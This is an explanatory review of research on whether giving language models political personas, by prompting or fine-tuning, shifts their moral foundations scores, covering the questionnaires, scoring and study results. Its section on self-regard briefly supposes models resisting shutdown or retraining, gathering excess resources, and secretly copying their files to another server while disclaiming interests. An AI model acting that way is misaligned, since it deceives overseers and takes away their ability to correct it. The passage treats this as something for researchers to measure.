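# Does tuning a language model toward a political viewpoint change its wider moral profile?

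## What are moral foundations, and what would count as spillover?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can speak from a political viewpoint. A user can ask for one ("answer as a conservative voter would"), or a developer can train one in by giving an already trained model examples of the answers it should give. It is an open question whether this also changes the model's moral judgements outside politics. A model trained to argue for lower taxes might also judge a disloyal friend more harshly, or give its own interests a different weight, without being trained to do either. Testing for this requires a measure of moral judgement that covers more than political opinions, and many researchers use one based on moral foundations theory, which comes from social psychology.

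### The foundations

Moral foundations theory is an attempt to explain why people and cultures disagree so much about right and wrong while returning to the same few themes. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set it out in 2004. They went through evolutionary psychology, cultural psychology and anthropology looking for the concerns on which cultures build their moralities, as Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, recount, and came back with five candidates: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, the kind of society that supplies most psychology samples.)

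Moral foundations theory holds that each foundation began as an answer to a problem that human ancestors faced. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the theorists' table of these problems. Care comes from the need to protect children, though its modern triggers also include baby seals. Fairness comes from the need to benefit from partnerships without being cheated, loyalty from the need to hold a coalition together, and authority from the need to get along within a hierarchy. Purity, which many authors call sanctity, comes from the need to avoid disease, and its typical emotion is disgust. The table lists immigration among purity's modern triggers, which suggests that moral and political matters will be hard to separate.

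According to the theory, everyone responds to all five foundations to some degree, but people give them different weights. Theorists call care and fairness the individualizing foundations because both protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment. Loyalty, authority and purity are the binding foundations, which hold groups together and mark their boundaries.

Haidt and others later proposed a sixth foundation, liberty, which is a resentment of domination and coercion. Its political leaning depends a good deal on how researchers word the items. *Political orientation, moral foundations, and COVID-19 social distancing* used nine liberty items. Six were about economic freedom and limits on government (for example, that successful business people may enjoy their wealth as they see fit), and three were about the freedom to live as one likes.

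Critics also complained that "fairness" combined two ideas. Atari and colleagues agreed and replaced it with equality (intuitions about equal treatment and equal outcomes) and proportionality (intuitions that people should be rewarded according to merit or contribution). They stress that these are not opposite ends of one scale, since a person can want both rewards for hard work and less inequality. The split is useful for studying political models because a left-wing and a right-wing speaker can both appeal to fairness when one means equality and the other means proportionality.

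### What liberals and conservatives score

The theory became famous for a claim about politics. In *When morality opposes justice*, Haidt and Graham (2007) proposed, as a first approximation, that liberals base their morality on care and fairness, while conservatives base theirs on all five foundations. By their arithmetic, fairness makes up half of a liberal's morality and a fifth of a conservative's.

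Jesse Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, tested the claim in four studies. In the first, people rated how relevant concerns such as violence or loyalty were to their moral thinking. In the second, they judged statements and scenarios. In the third, they reacted to taboo trade-offs, such as kicking a dog in the head for money. The fourth examined the use of foundation-related words in sermons. The first two studies had 3,825 participants combined and the third had 8,193, according to PsyPost (2010), a psychology news site. Across all four studies, liberals endorsed and used care and fairness more than the other three foundations, while conservatives drew on the five more equally.

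Liberals and conservatives differ in the shape of their moral profiles. Scores drop steeply from the individualizing to the binding foundations among liberals, and less steeply among conservatives. Atari and colleagues report that later work has replicated this American pattern several times, with liberals only slightly ahead on care and fairness. High scores on all the foundations don't make conservatives more moral than liberals. PsyPost notes in its account of the study that a concern for authority can lead to prudent discipline or to blind obedience.

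### Three instruments, and how to score them

The standard instrument is Jesse Graham, Haidt and Nosek's *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008), whose 30-item version is called the MFQ-30. In the first of its two parts, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). In the second, they rate their agreement with statements, also from 0 to 5. Each foundation has six items, three in each part. Two further items are unscored and are included to catch people who are not reading. One is about whether someone was good at maths, which should get a low rating, and the other is about whether it is better to do good than bad.

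Loyalty, for example, has six items. The three relevance items concern love of country, betrayal of one's group and lack of loyalty. The three agreement items concern pride in the country's history, loyalty to family members who have done wrong, and being a team player. If a model rates these items 3, 2, 4, 1, 2 and 3, the ratings add up to 15, and dividing by 6 gives a loyalty score of 2.5. The original scoring sheet uses the sum, which runs from 0 to 30, but many researchers divide by the number of items to return to the 0–5 scale.

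Now suppose the same model scores 3.8 on care, 3.6 on fairness, 2.3 on authority and 1.5 on purity. A common summary, which *Moral values, social ideologies and threat-based cognition* also uses, is to average within each cluster:

- individualizing: (3.8 + 3.6) / 2 = 3.7
- binding: (2.5 + 2.3 + 1.5) / 3 = 2.1
- gap: 3.7 − 2.1 = 1.6

For comparison, the scoring sheet lists the average politically moderate American's scores as 20.2, 20.5, 16.0, 16.5 and 12.6 out of 30. Dividing these by six and averaging within each group gives an individualizing score of about 3.39, a binding score of about 2.51 and a gap of 0.89. The imaginary model has a larger gap, which the theory associates with liberals.

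Combining the five foundation scores into two has some empirical support. In the sample of 1,282 Norwegians that *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) uses as its human reference, care and fairness correlate at 0.61 and the binding foundations (loyalty, authority and purity) correlate with one another at 0.64 to 0.67, while correlations between the two clusters range from 0.08 to 0.37. But the gap between the two scores can widen by the same amount whether care and fairness rise or the binding foundations fall, so a study that reports only the gap cannot show which of these very different changes occurred in a model.

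Scales also vary between studies, so comparing raw numbers can mislead. Andersen and Dichas score each item from 1 to 6 and report sums from 6 to 36. Divided by six, the Norwegian gap is about 0.94 per item, close to the American moderates' figure.

Atari and colleagues developed the revised questionnaire, the MFQ-2, by cutting down a pool of 116 statements through rounds of testing, using data from 25 populations in all. The final version has 36 statements, six each for care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity, and no longer includes relevance ratings. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well), and the score for a foundation is again the average of its six items.

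Both questionnaires cover mostly general principles, which a person may hold without applying. Clifford, Iyengar and colleagues (2015), in *Moral foundations vignettes*, therefore wrote short scenes of wrongdoing for people to judge. Every scene begins with "You see", is 14–17 words long and shows a stranger violating one foundation and, as far as possible, no other. Respondents rated how wrong the behaviour was on a five-point scale from 0 to 4, then picked the reason it was wrong. The researchers kept a scene only if at least 60 per cent of respondents chose the intended foundation and fewer than 20 per cent chose any particular other one. The remaining 132 scenes include some that break a social convention without being immoral, such as drinking coffee with a spoon. These serve as a control, because a respondent who rates them as seriously wrong is probably condemning everything.

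| Foundation | MFQ-30 | MFQ-2 | Vignette, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | "Whether or not someone was cruel" | "We should all care for people who are in emotional pain" | A girl laughs at a student who forgets her lines in the school play |
| Fairness | "Whether or not someone acted unfairly" | Equality: "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income". Proportionality: "I think people should be rewarded in proportion to what they contribute" | A runner takes a shortcut to win a marathon |
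| Loyalty | "Whether or not someone showed a lack of loyalty" | "Everyone should love their own community" | A coach celebrates with the team that has just beaten his own |
| Authority | "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn" | "We all need to learn from our elders" | An intern disobeys an order to dress professionally |
| Purity | "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue" | "I believe chastity is an important virtue" | A morgue worker eats his pizza off a dead body |

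Researchers give these items to a language model much as they would to a person, usually one at a time. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) sent each vignette as a separate request, which listed the five answers and told the model to reply with a number. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024) did something similar with the MFQ-2 in eight languages.

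A model's answer to the same question can vary from run to run. To account for this, researchers can ask the question repeatedly and average the answers, as Kirgis did, asking most models each question ten times. They can also take the average of the possible answers, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. On a six-point scale, where p(k) is the probability of answer k, the item score is the sum of k × p(k) over k from 1 to 6. For example, if a model gives a probability of 0.1 to 3, 0.6 to 4 and 0.3 to 5, its score is 0.3 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 4.2. It is doubtful that such a score means the same thing for a model as for a person, and showing that it does would require separate evidence.

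### Ways of giving a model a political persona

The easiest way to steer a model toward a political viewpoint is a persona prompt, a description of who the model should speak as, placed before the question. It usually goes in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer writes before any conversation starts. Andersen and Dichas put a short Norwegian description of an adult survey respondent there and left the questionnaire item unchanged. In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains a handful of questions with the answers that, say, a committed liberal would give, and the model answers the next question in a similar way. Neither method alters the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, so the effect lasts only while the added text is in the prompt.

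Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts paired with desired answers and adjusts the weights to make each desired answer more probable, word by word. Adjusting every weight in a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so many developers train low-rank adapters. They freeze each original weight matrix W and learn a small correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so that the model uses W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 16, they learn 131,072 numbers instead of nearly 16.8 million.

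Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. For a political persona, the pair might be a left-wing and a right-wing answer to a question about rent control. The model learns from the contrast between them, whereas supervised fine-tuning would give it only one side to imitate.

Spillover from training is more surprising than spillover from prompting, and a developer is less likely to notice it. An instruction to answer as a conservative doesn't limit the role to particular topics, so a human actor who received it could reasonably apply it to a question about a disrespectful teenager as well as to one about taxes. A thousand training answers about tax policy contain no such instruction. If a model trained on them then judges the teenager differently, it has generalized from taxes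 to teenagers without being asked to.

### Three rings of spillover

Spillover is a change on matters that the political prompt or training data did not cover, whether closely related to the covered topics or further removed. For example, if a developer fine-tunes a model only on right-wing answers about taxation and immigration, a change in its answers on any other subject would be spillover.

The closest kind of spillover is to other political topics. The model may also move to the right on gun control or climate policy. Since people's opinions tend to come in such bundles, a developer who wanted a conservative voice might welcome this, while one who wanted only a particular position on tax policy would not.

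The middle ring consists of moral questions without political content, such as how wrong it is for someone to throw a cat across the room for scratching the furniture or for a woman to lie about her days of leave. Moral foundations instruments are supposed to measure judgments on these questions.

The outermost ring contains everyday matters, such as a recipe, a letter of condolence, a bug in a program, or advice to someone who has quarrelled with a sister. A political persona gives no obvious reason for any change here, so a change would be the hardest to excuse. It would probably also be the hardest to find, because there is no standard questionnaire for it.

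The instruments only partly fit the middle ring, because some of their items are about political topics. The MFQ-30 has items on how governments should make laws, whether rich children should inherit money and the different roles of men and women in society. The overlap with politics is greater in the MFQ-2, where all six equality items concern how money, resources or rewards should be divided, and four mention equal money or income outright. If a model trained on left-wing economics scores higher on equality, it is very likely just repeating the views it was trained on in its survey answers.

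Clifford and colleagues anticipated this problem in work on humans. They kept overtly political content and references to particular social groups out of their vignettes so that the test itself would not create a link between morality and politics. A few scenes are still close to political (in one, a man tells his fiancée to switch to his political party), but the vignettes are better evidence for the middle ring than the MFQ is. MFQ results are more convincing when researchers break them down by item.

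The natural baseline for measuring any of these changes is the model before fine-tuning. But almost any further training can shift a model's answers a little, so a careful study also needs a matched control, trained the same way on data without the political slant. If the loyalty score rises from 2.5 to 3.1 after political training and to 2.8 after the control training, only 0.3 of the 0.6-point rise can be attributed to the political slant.

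### How much moral change a faithful persona should bring

Spillover in the middle ring need not be a defect. People's moral views correlate with their politics, so a model that speaks as a conservative but has the moral profile of a typical liberal would represent conservatives poorly. That would make it less useful to a political scientist who wanted to simulate voters.

Psychologists disagree about why moral intuitions and political views go together. Haidt and his colleagues treat political views as growing out of moral intuitions. Another possibility is that people answer moral questionnaires with particular groups in mind. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* tested this by rewriting the items so that the target was explicitly liberal or explicitly conservative, and found that the difference between left and right depended on the target. The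 same ambiguity could arise in a model. If its authority score rises after conservative training, the model may have become more deferential in general, or it may now interpret "authority" as the police where the starting model interpreted it as something closer to a health agency.

Whatever their cause, the moral differences between liberals and conservatives give a benchmark for the size of any spillover, and they are smaller than the theory's fame suggests. Clifford and colleagues measured the correlation between conservatism and each foundation in 416 respondents aged 18 to 40, once with the MFQ and once with their vignettes. A positive correlation means that conservatives scored higher.

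| Foundation | Correlation with conservatism, MFQ | Correlation with conservatism, vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.16 | −0.05 for emotional harm, −0.20 for physical harm |
| Fairness | −0.25 | −0.01 |
| Loyalty | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Authority | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Purity | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Liberty | not measured | −0.15 |

Squaring the MFQ correlations gives the share of variation in moral scores associated with politics, which is 3 to 6 per cent. Loyalty scores in the Norwegian sample have a standard deviation of about 0.77 on the item scale, so with a correlation of 0.22, two people two standard deviations apart in their politics would differ on loyalty by about a third of a point on average. This estimate is rough because it combines an American correlation with a Norwegian standard deviation. The true figure for committed partisans may well be larger, since the MFQ's scoring sheet describes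 liberals as "much lower" on the binding foundations. Still, if a conservative persona moves a model's loyalty score by two points, that is much more than these correlations would predict.

In the fairness row, conservatives score lower than liberals on the MFQ, but politics makes no difference on the vignettes. Clifford and colleagues suspect this is because the vignettes depict cheating and free riding, which violate proportional fairness, rather than unequal outcomes. So a model with a right-wing persona that becomes less supportive of income equality is behaving like the people it imitates. But if it starts to excuse cheating in a marathon, its developer cannot attribute that change to accurate imitation.

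People also find this kind of imitation difficult. Jesse Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) had 2,212 Americans fill in the questionnaire, some with their own answers and others as they thought a typical liberal or a typical conservative would. Those answering as a typical liberal or conservative got the direction of the differences between the two groups right but exaggerated their size. Language models learn from text written by such people, so an exaggerated persona would not be very surprising. A moral shift after political tuning should therefore be compared with the differences between real liberals and conservatives in direction, in size, and in which foundations are involved.

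### Three senses of self-regard

Some researchers also want to know whether political training changes how a model treats its own interests. Self-regard here means the weight a model gives to its own payoff, resources, continuation or worth. It is not a moral foundation, and the foundation scores are a bad substitute for measuring it. Nearly all of the MFQ-30 concerns how other people behave or what society should value. The vignettes do include self-interest, but as a fault in other people. Clifford and colleagues built their loyalty scenes around people who put their own interests ahead of their group's, so a model whose loyalty score falls has become more lenient towards those people but may or may not have become more selfish itself.

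The term covers at least three things, which need different tests. The simplest is the weight placed on one's own payoff. A researcher can test this by asking the model to divide ten points between itself and a stranger, or to play a bargaining game, and counting what it keeps. Among the moral foundations measures, the third study by Graham, Haidt and Nosek comes closest to this, because respondents weighed a moral rule against money for themselves. Points and dollars are of no use to a model, however, so a selfish split may only imitate how people play such games.

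A second sense is the pursuit of resources or self-preservation. A model shows this if it collects more access, money or computing power than its task needs, or if it resists attempts to shut it down or retrain it. This sense matters most for safety, and behaviour in a realistic setting is much better evidence for it than answers to a questionnaire.

The last is a model's claims about its own worth: that its interests count, that it deserves consideration, or that it ranks above or below a human being. These claims are easy to elicit and to shift, since a few training examples about the moral standing of machines could change them without affecting the model's behavior. The three can vary independently. A model may split the points evenly and hand over control when told to, yet still claim that its welfare matters. An average across the three would hide a model that disclaims all interests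 while secretly copying its files to a second server.

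## What do models score on these instruments, and what does a political prompt change?

### Models without a persona

The effect of a political prompt is a change from the moral profile a model has without one. Kirgis measured this baseline by having 21 models from six providers (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) rate 116 of the moral foundations vignettes, and compared the results with human ratings from Clifford and colleagues' original survey. Models and people put the foundations in roughly the same order of seriousness. But on average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more wrong than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity as less wrong. The largest difference was on loyalty, where OpenAI's models gave especially lenient ratings.

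Moral foundations theory associates this pattern with liberals, but politics may not explain all of it. Kirgis suggests, but did not test, that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly. In one loyalty vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year, and a model that judges him leniently may have learned to value candour. General strictness also varies between providers. Most models gave ratings near zero to the control scenes of merely unconventional behaviour, but the xAI and Meta models rated them at least as harshly as people did.

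Results on the MFQ-30 are similar but differ in emphasis. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) gave the questionnaire to 15 models ten times each with no persona. The table compares the models' average scores with those of politically moderate Americans on the same 0–5 scale.

| Foundation | Average of 15 models | Moderate Americans | Difference |
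|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.11 | 3.37 | +0.74 |
| Fairness | 4.41 | 3.42 | +0.99 |
| Loyalty | 2.53 | 2.67 | −0.14 |
| Authority | 2.55 | 2.75 | −0.20 |
| Purity | 1.95 | 2.10 | −0.15 |

The gap between the individualizing and binding foundations is 1.92 for the models and 0.89 for the moderates. Nearly all of the difference comes from the models' high scores on care and fairness. On the vignettes, the models stood out most for their leniency about disloyalty. The models lean the way liberals do on both instruments, but the foundations responsible for the lean differ.

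Kirgis also found that larger and more capable models are further from the human ratings at almost every provider. They give less weight to loyalty and authority and more to care, fairness and liberty. Costa and colleagues' scores only partly support this. In OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, the gap grows from 0.47 in the smallest model to 3.07 in the largest. But of the six series they tested at more than one size, the gap grows with size in three and shrinks in three (Claude 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4). Kirgis's newest models date from 2025, so it is unclear whether the trend continued in the much stronger models of 2026.

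Older models scored differently. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023), Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues gave the MFQ-30 to four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and to Google's PaLM, asking each question 50 times and taking the most common answer. They measured each model's distance from liberals, moderates and conservatives by adding up the absolute differences between its five foundation scores and each group's averages. The groups came from three samples: anonymous internet users, Americans and South Koreans. With no political prompt, the GPT-3 version called DaVinci2 was 1.23 points from the anonymous conservatives and 4.03 from the anonymous liberals. Two smaller versions and PaLM were also closest to a conservative group, though PaLM was almost as close to Korean moderates (0.93) as to Korean conservatives (0.90). DaVinci3, which the researchers believe OpenAI had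 trained further on human feedback, was closest to moderates.

A model can look conservative on this measure just by giving all the questions similar ratings, because conservatives have flatter profiles than liberals. That may well explain the results for the two smallest versions, which were far from every human group. It is a less convincing explanation for DaVinci2, which rated care and fairness highest.

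Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, found no consistent political leaning. They gave moral statements from Graham, Haidt and Nosek's 2009 study to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek's chat model and an uncensored open model, Wizard-Vicuna 30B, and pooled the answers. Without an assigned persona, the models scored higher than both human liberals and human conservatives on every moral foundation. They differed from liberals most on purity (d = 1.71) and authority (1.51), and from conservatives most on fairness (1.17). Here d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large.

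Smith-Vaniz and colleagues acknowledge that a habit of agreeing with statements could produce this result. It could also explain much of the conflict with Kirgis, since agreeing with everything raises a model's binding scores on a questionnaire, while the vignettes contain no statements to agree with. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues also describe a scale from 1 to 6, but their printed prompt asks for answers from 0 to 5, so their comparisons between prompts are more reliable than their comparisons with people.

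### Adding a political prompt

Smith-Vaniz and colleagues next told the same models to answer from the perspective of someone with a liberal or a conservative ideology. The liberal instruction lowered agreement with purity statements by 1.67 points and with authority statements by 1.59, while care and fairness stayed about the same. The conservative instruction changed very little, and the only statistically significant change was a drop of a third of a point in fairness. If the models had started out liberal, one would expect the conservative instruction to move them further than the liberal one.

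Interpreting a shift of a third of a point requires knowing how much a model's answers vary anyway. Münker (2025), in *Political Bias in LLMs*, tested this with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each answered the MFQ 50 times under four conditions: no persona, and a prompt to be "politically and ethically" liberal, moderate or conservative. That made 2,400 completed questionnaires. Münker reports the variance in repeated answers to the same question for seven of the models:

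| Condition | Average variance | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| Liberal | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| Conservative | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Moderate | 0.37 | 0.01 | 1.12 |

A variance of 0.24 means a standard deviation of about half a point on a single item. If the six items of a foundation vary independently, the foundation score has a standard deviation of about 0.2. One run of the questionnaire could easily miss a real shift of that size or suggest one that isn't there. The moderate persona was the least stable only because of one model, Qwen 72B. Without it, the average variance is about 0.25 for the moderate persona and 0.26 for the conservative one. Münker suggests instead that the moderate persona was the least stable because "moderate" is an ambiguous word.

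Some of these shifts could come from the political items in the questionnaires. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) mostly avoids this problem by using quarrels between friends, relatives and partners. Its 131 cases come from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and human judges had split evenly on each one. Four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B) rated who was to blame, from 1 for the person who posted to 5 for the other people involved. The models answered as 500 personas, each with an age, gender, country, social class, personality and political ideology.

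Political ideology and personality had the strongest and most consistent effects, while social class made no significant difference to blame. Libertarian-left personas blamed the author least and authoritarian-right personas most. Liu and colleagues also scored the personas' judgments on the moral foundations. Conservative personas put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity, and liberal personas put more on care and fairness. In debates between two personas that disagreed, authoritarian personas reached agreement less often and appealed more to authority, while libertarian-left personas appealed more to emotion.

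This is spillover into the middle ring, since a quarrel with a sister has nothing to do with tax policy. But the prompt included an instruction that the model's judgment should reflect every aspect of its identity, including its political ideology. The result shows that models, when instructed, reproduce the way a person's politics might colour their view of a family argument. They might not do so if the prompt mentioned politics only in passing.

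Abdulhai and colleagues tested political prompts with a donation task rather than a moral questionnaire. They told DaVinci2 "You are politically conservative", or liberal or moderate, and then asked it in conversation to donate to the charity Save the Children. If it agreed, they let it choose from five amounts between $10 and $250. The average donation was $93 with no prompt, $96 with the liberal prompt, $79 with the moderate one and $24 with the conservative one. The conservative average was low because the model usually refused to donate.

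The moral scores would not have predicted the average donation of $24 under the conservative prompt. Conservatives score higher on loyalty than liberals do, yet when the researchers used a prompt chosen to raise the loyalty score ("You would sacrifice yourself for your country"), the average donation rose to $145. Abdulhai and colleagues also cite research in which American conservatives donated more than liberals. The $24 average is very uncertain, with a reported spread of plus or minus $51. Still, it is one of the few results on an everyday decision, and it suggests that a political prompt can change behaviour in ways a developer would not expect from a moral questionnaire or from knowledge of real partisans.

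### Likeness or caricature

The conservative personas mostly do not resemble the people they are supposed to represent. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues prompted their models with either the one-line instructions or one of 28 invented biographies, 14 for each side, and compared the answers with those of human liberals and conservatives. They based the biographies on traits associated with each group in Pew Research Center surveys. One conservative biography describes a 61-year-old Protestant who owns a struggling hardware store in small-town Iowa. The table gives the size of the difference (d) between each persona and the corresponding human group, so smaller numbers mean a closer match.

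| Foundation | Liberal instruction | Conservative instruction | Liberal biographies | Conservative biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Fairness | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Loyalty | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Authority | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 2.64 |
| Purity | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 2.30 |

With the liberal instruction, the models scored fairly close to real liberals. With the conservative biographies, they scored almost 1.4 points higher on a six-point scale than real conservatives did on authority and purity. This is a caricature, because it exaggerates the traits conservatives are known for. With the plain conservative instruction, the models also scored higher than real conservatives on care and fairness. No stereotype of conservatives would predict that, so a general tendency to agree is a better explanation.

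Münker also found that models imitated liberals more closely than conservatives. Across the 12 models and three human samples, the liberal persona's average distance from real liberals was 0.67, while the conservative persona's average distance from real conservatives was 0.97. Münker calls the measure a squared error in one place and an absolute difference in another, so the ranking is more reliable than the numbers. For most of the models, the moderate persona was closer to the anonymous conservatives than the conservative persona was. In Llama 3 70B, the distance was 0.57 for the moderate persona and 1.36 for the conservative one. Abdulhai and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern in DaVinci2, which resembled conservatives less when told to be one than with no prompt. The prompt lowered its fairness score, although real conservatives care a good deal about fairness.

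The human samples may partly explain these results. All of these comparisons use data collected around 2009 to 2012, and American conservatism has changed since then. Liberals also far outnumbered conservatives in the sample that Smith-Vaniz and colleagues used.

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, measured exaggeration more directly. They had six models predict how Republicans and Democrats would answer, and compared the predictions with the MFQ responses of 919 people whose party affiliation was known. Their hypothesis was that models, like people, start from a real difference between two groups and stretch it. For the group with the higher average, they write this as

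predicted average = (1 + γ) × own group's real average − γ × other group's real average.

The prediction is accurate when γ = 0 and overshoots by half of the real difference between the parties when γ = 0.5. Suppose Republicans really averaged 3.0 on loyalty and Democrats 2.4. A model with γ = 0.9 would predict 1.9 × 3.0 − 0.9 × 2.4 = 3.54 for Republicans, which is 0.54 too high.

On the MFQ, the average γ was 0.90 for Qwen2.5-72B, 0.60 for GPT-4, 0.45 for Gemini Pro, 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.02 for Llama 2 70B. Only Llama 3 8B had a negative average, −0.33, and it underestimated Republicans on loyalty, authority and purity. The other models generally overestimated Republicans and underestimated Democrats. For Republicans, the exaggeration was greatest on loyalty and authority and small on care and purity. γ also varied widely around these averages. For GPT-4, its standard deviation was 1.13,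 almost twice the average.

Jesse Graham, Nosek and Haidt found that people exaggerate too. Jeoung and colleagues had no human predictions for the MFQ, but they did for policy questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. On those questions, people had a γ of 0.44 and the models ranged from 0.59 to 1.66, so the models exaggerated more than people did. A model that overestimates Republicans' concern for loyalty when predicting their answers would probably also overdo it when playing a Republican, though the two tasks aren't quite the same.

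Instructions can reduce some of this exaggeration. Jeoung and colleagues showed the models their own answers, explained the tendency to overweight a group's most distinctive traits, and asked for a revision. On their measure of how strongly the MFQ predictions favour such traits, GPT-4's score fell from 157 to 18, below the 23 they calculated for real respondents. Llama 3 8B's score rose slightly from 19.

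### Susceptibility and robustness

A persona can shift a model's average answers to moral questions and make those answers more or less consistent from run to run. Costa and colleagues defined a measure for each effect. They had 15 models play 100 personas from an existing collection, not selected for politics, and asked each persona each of the 30 scored MFQ questions ten times, for a total of 30,000 requests per model. For every persona p and question q, they calculated the mean μ(p,q) and standard deviation σ(p,q) of the ten answers.

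Moral robustness, R, is stability within a persona:

R = 1 / (average of σ(p,q) over all personas and questions).

Moral susceptibility, S, is variation between personas:

S = average over all questions of τ(q), where τ(q) is the standard deviation of μ(p,q) across the personas.

For example, suppose four personas have mean answers of 2, 3, 3 and 4 to one question. Their overall mean is 3 and the squared deviations are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the variance is 0.5 and τ is about 0.71. If each persona's repeated answers have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the other questions give the same values, the model has S = 0.71 and R = 10.

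The table lists the results for all 15 models and the gap between each model's individualizing and binding scores without a persona.

| Model | Gap, no persona | Robustness R | Susceptibility S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.33 | 107.7 | 0.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.67 | 92.0 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.76 | 27.7 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 14.5 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.71 | 12.9 | 0.66 |
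| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.47 | 12.3 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 2.52 | 11.3 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.10 | 10.0 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 2.20 | 9.8 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.62 | 4.6 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.74 | 4.4 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.41 | 4.1 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.47 | 3.3 | 0.92 |
| Grok 4 | 2.03 | 3.3 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.75 | 3.3 | 0.70 |

Robustness varies greatly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an R of 108, which corresponds to an average standard deviation of less than 0.01, so it gave almost the same answer every time. An R of 3.3 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.3. These figures apply only at the researchers' sampling temperature of 0.1. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into picking each word, and robustness falls quickly as it rises.

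Susceptibility varies much less than robustness, with the highest value only 1.6 times the lowest, and the two are almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03). Consistent answers therefore don't indicate that a model resists personas. The two Claude models are by far the most consistent, but a persona shifts their answers about as much as the average model's.

Costa and colleagues conclude that robustness comes mainly from post-training, the stage at which each developer shapes a model's behaviour, and that susceptibility comes mainly from pre-training on large bodies of text, which is similar across developers. The evidence for the claim about robustness is strong, since the developer accounts for 96 per cent of the variation in its logarithm. The evidence for the claim about susceptibility is weaker. The developer still accounts for about 54 per cent of the variation, and although a test with only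 15 models cannot distinguish that from chance (p = 0.14), this result is not good evidence that the developer has no effect.

Personas that were not chosen for their politics change scores on the binding foundations (loyalty, authority and purity) about one and a half times as much as scores on care and fairness, perhaps because care and fairness scores are already close to the top of the scale. Averaged over the 15 models, susceptibility is 0.63 for care and 0.55 for fairness. Since all five foundations have the same number of questions, the overall average of 0.78 implies about 0.91 for the binding foundations. One persona raised the average authority score from 2.55 to 4.58 and purity from 1.95 to 4.40, a bigger change than most of the political prompts produced. If a conservative prompt raises a model's binding scores, part of the rise could therefore come from playing a character at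 all. An experiment could separate the two effects by comparing political personas with a set of apolitical ones, which none of the studies of political prompts did in this way.

### From moral instructions to political positions

In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether a moral prompt changes a model's political position. They gave each of 12 models, including GPT-5.2, questionnaire answers that either endorsed or rejected one moral foundation, and told the model that these answers described its own moral orientation. The model then took the Political Compass Test, which uses 62 statements to score a respondent from −10 to 10 on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). The table shows how far the models' average score moved when the answers endorsed a foundation rather than rejected it.

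| Foundation | Economic axis (positive = right) | Social axis (positive = authoritarian) |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.76 | −3.67 |
| Fairness | −6.52 | −3.89 |
| Loyalty | +1.81 | +5.36 |
| Authority | +2.90 | +6.80 |
| Purity | +0.61 | +4.83 |

The individualizing foundations moved models toward the libertarian left, and the binding foundations made them more authoritarian, which matches the human pattern. The binding foundations had much less effect on economic views. The shift for authority on the social axis rose from 6.80 to 9.28 when Yuan and colleagues asked a model to act as a political strategist choosing the answers most likely to attract a voter with the given morals.

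Overlap between the MFQ and the political questions can't fully explain these shifts. A model that has just endorsed the MFQ's item on inherited wealth will naturally answer economic questions further to the left. But Yuan and colleagues also tried a version without the MFQ, in which they told the model only that it strongly endorsed or rejected the named foundation. The shifts were similar or larger, at −6.54 on the economic axis for fairness and +9.12 on the social axis for authority.

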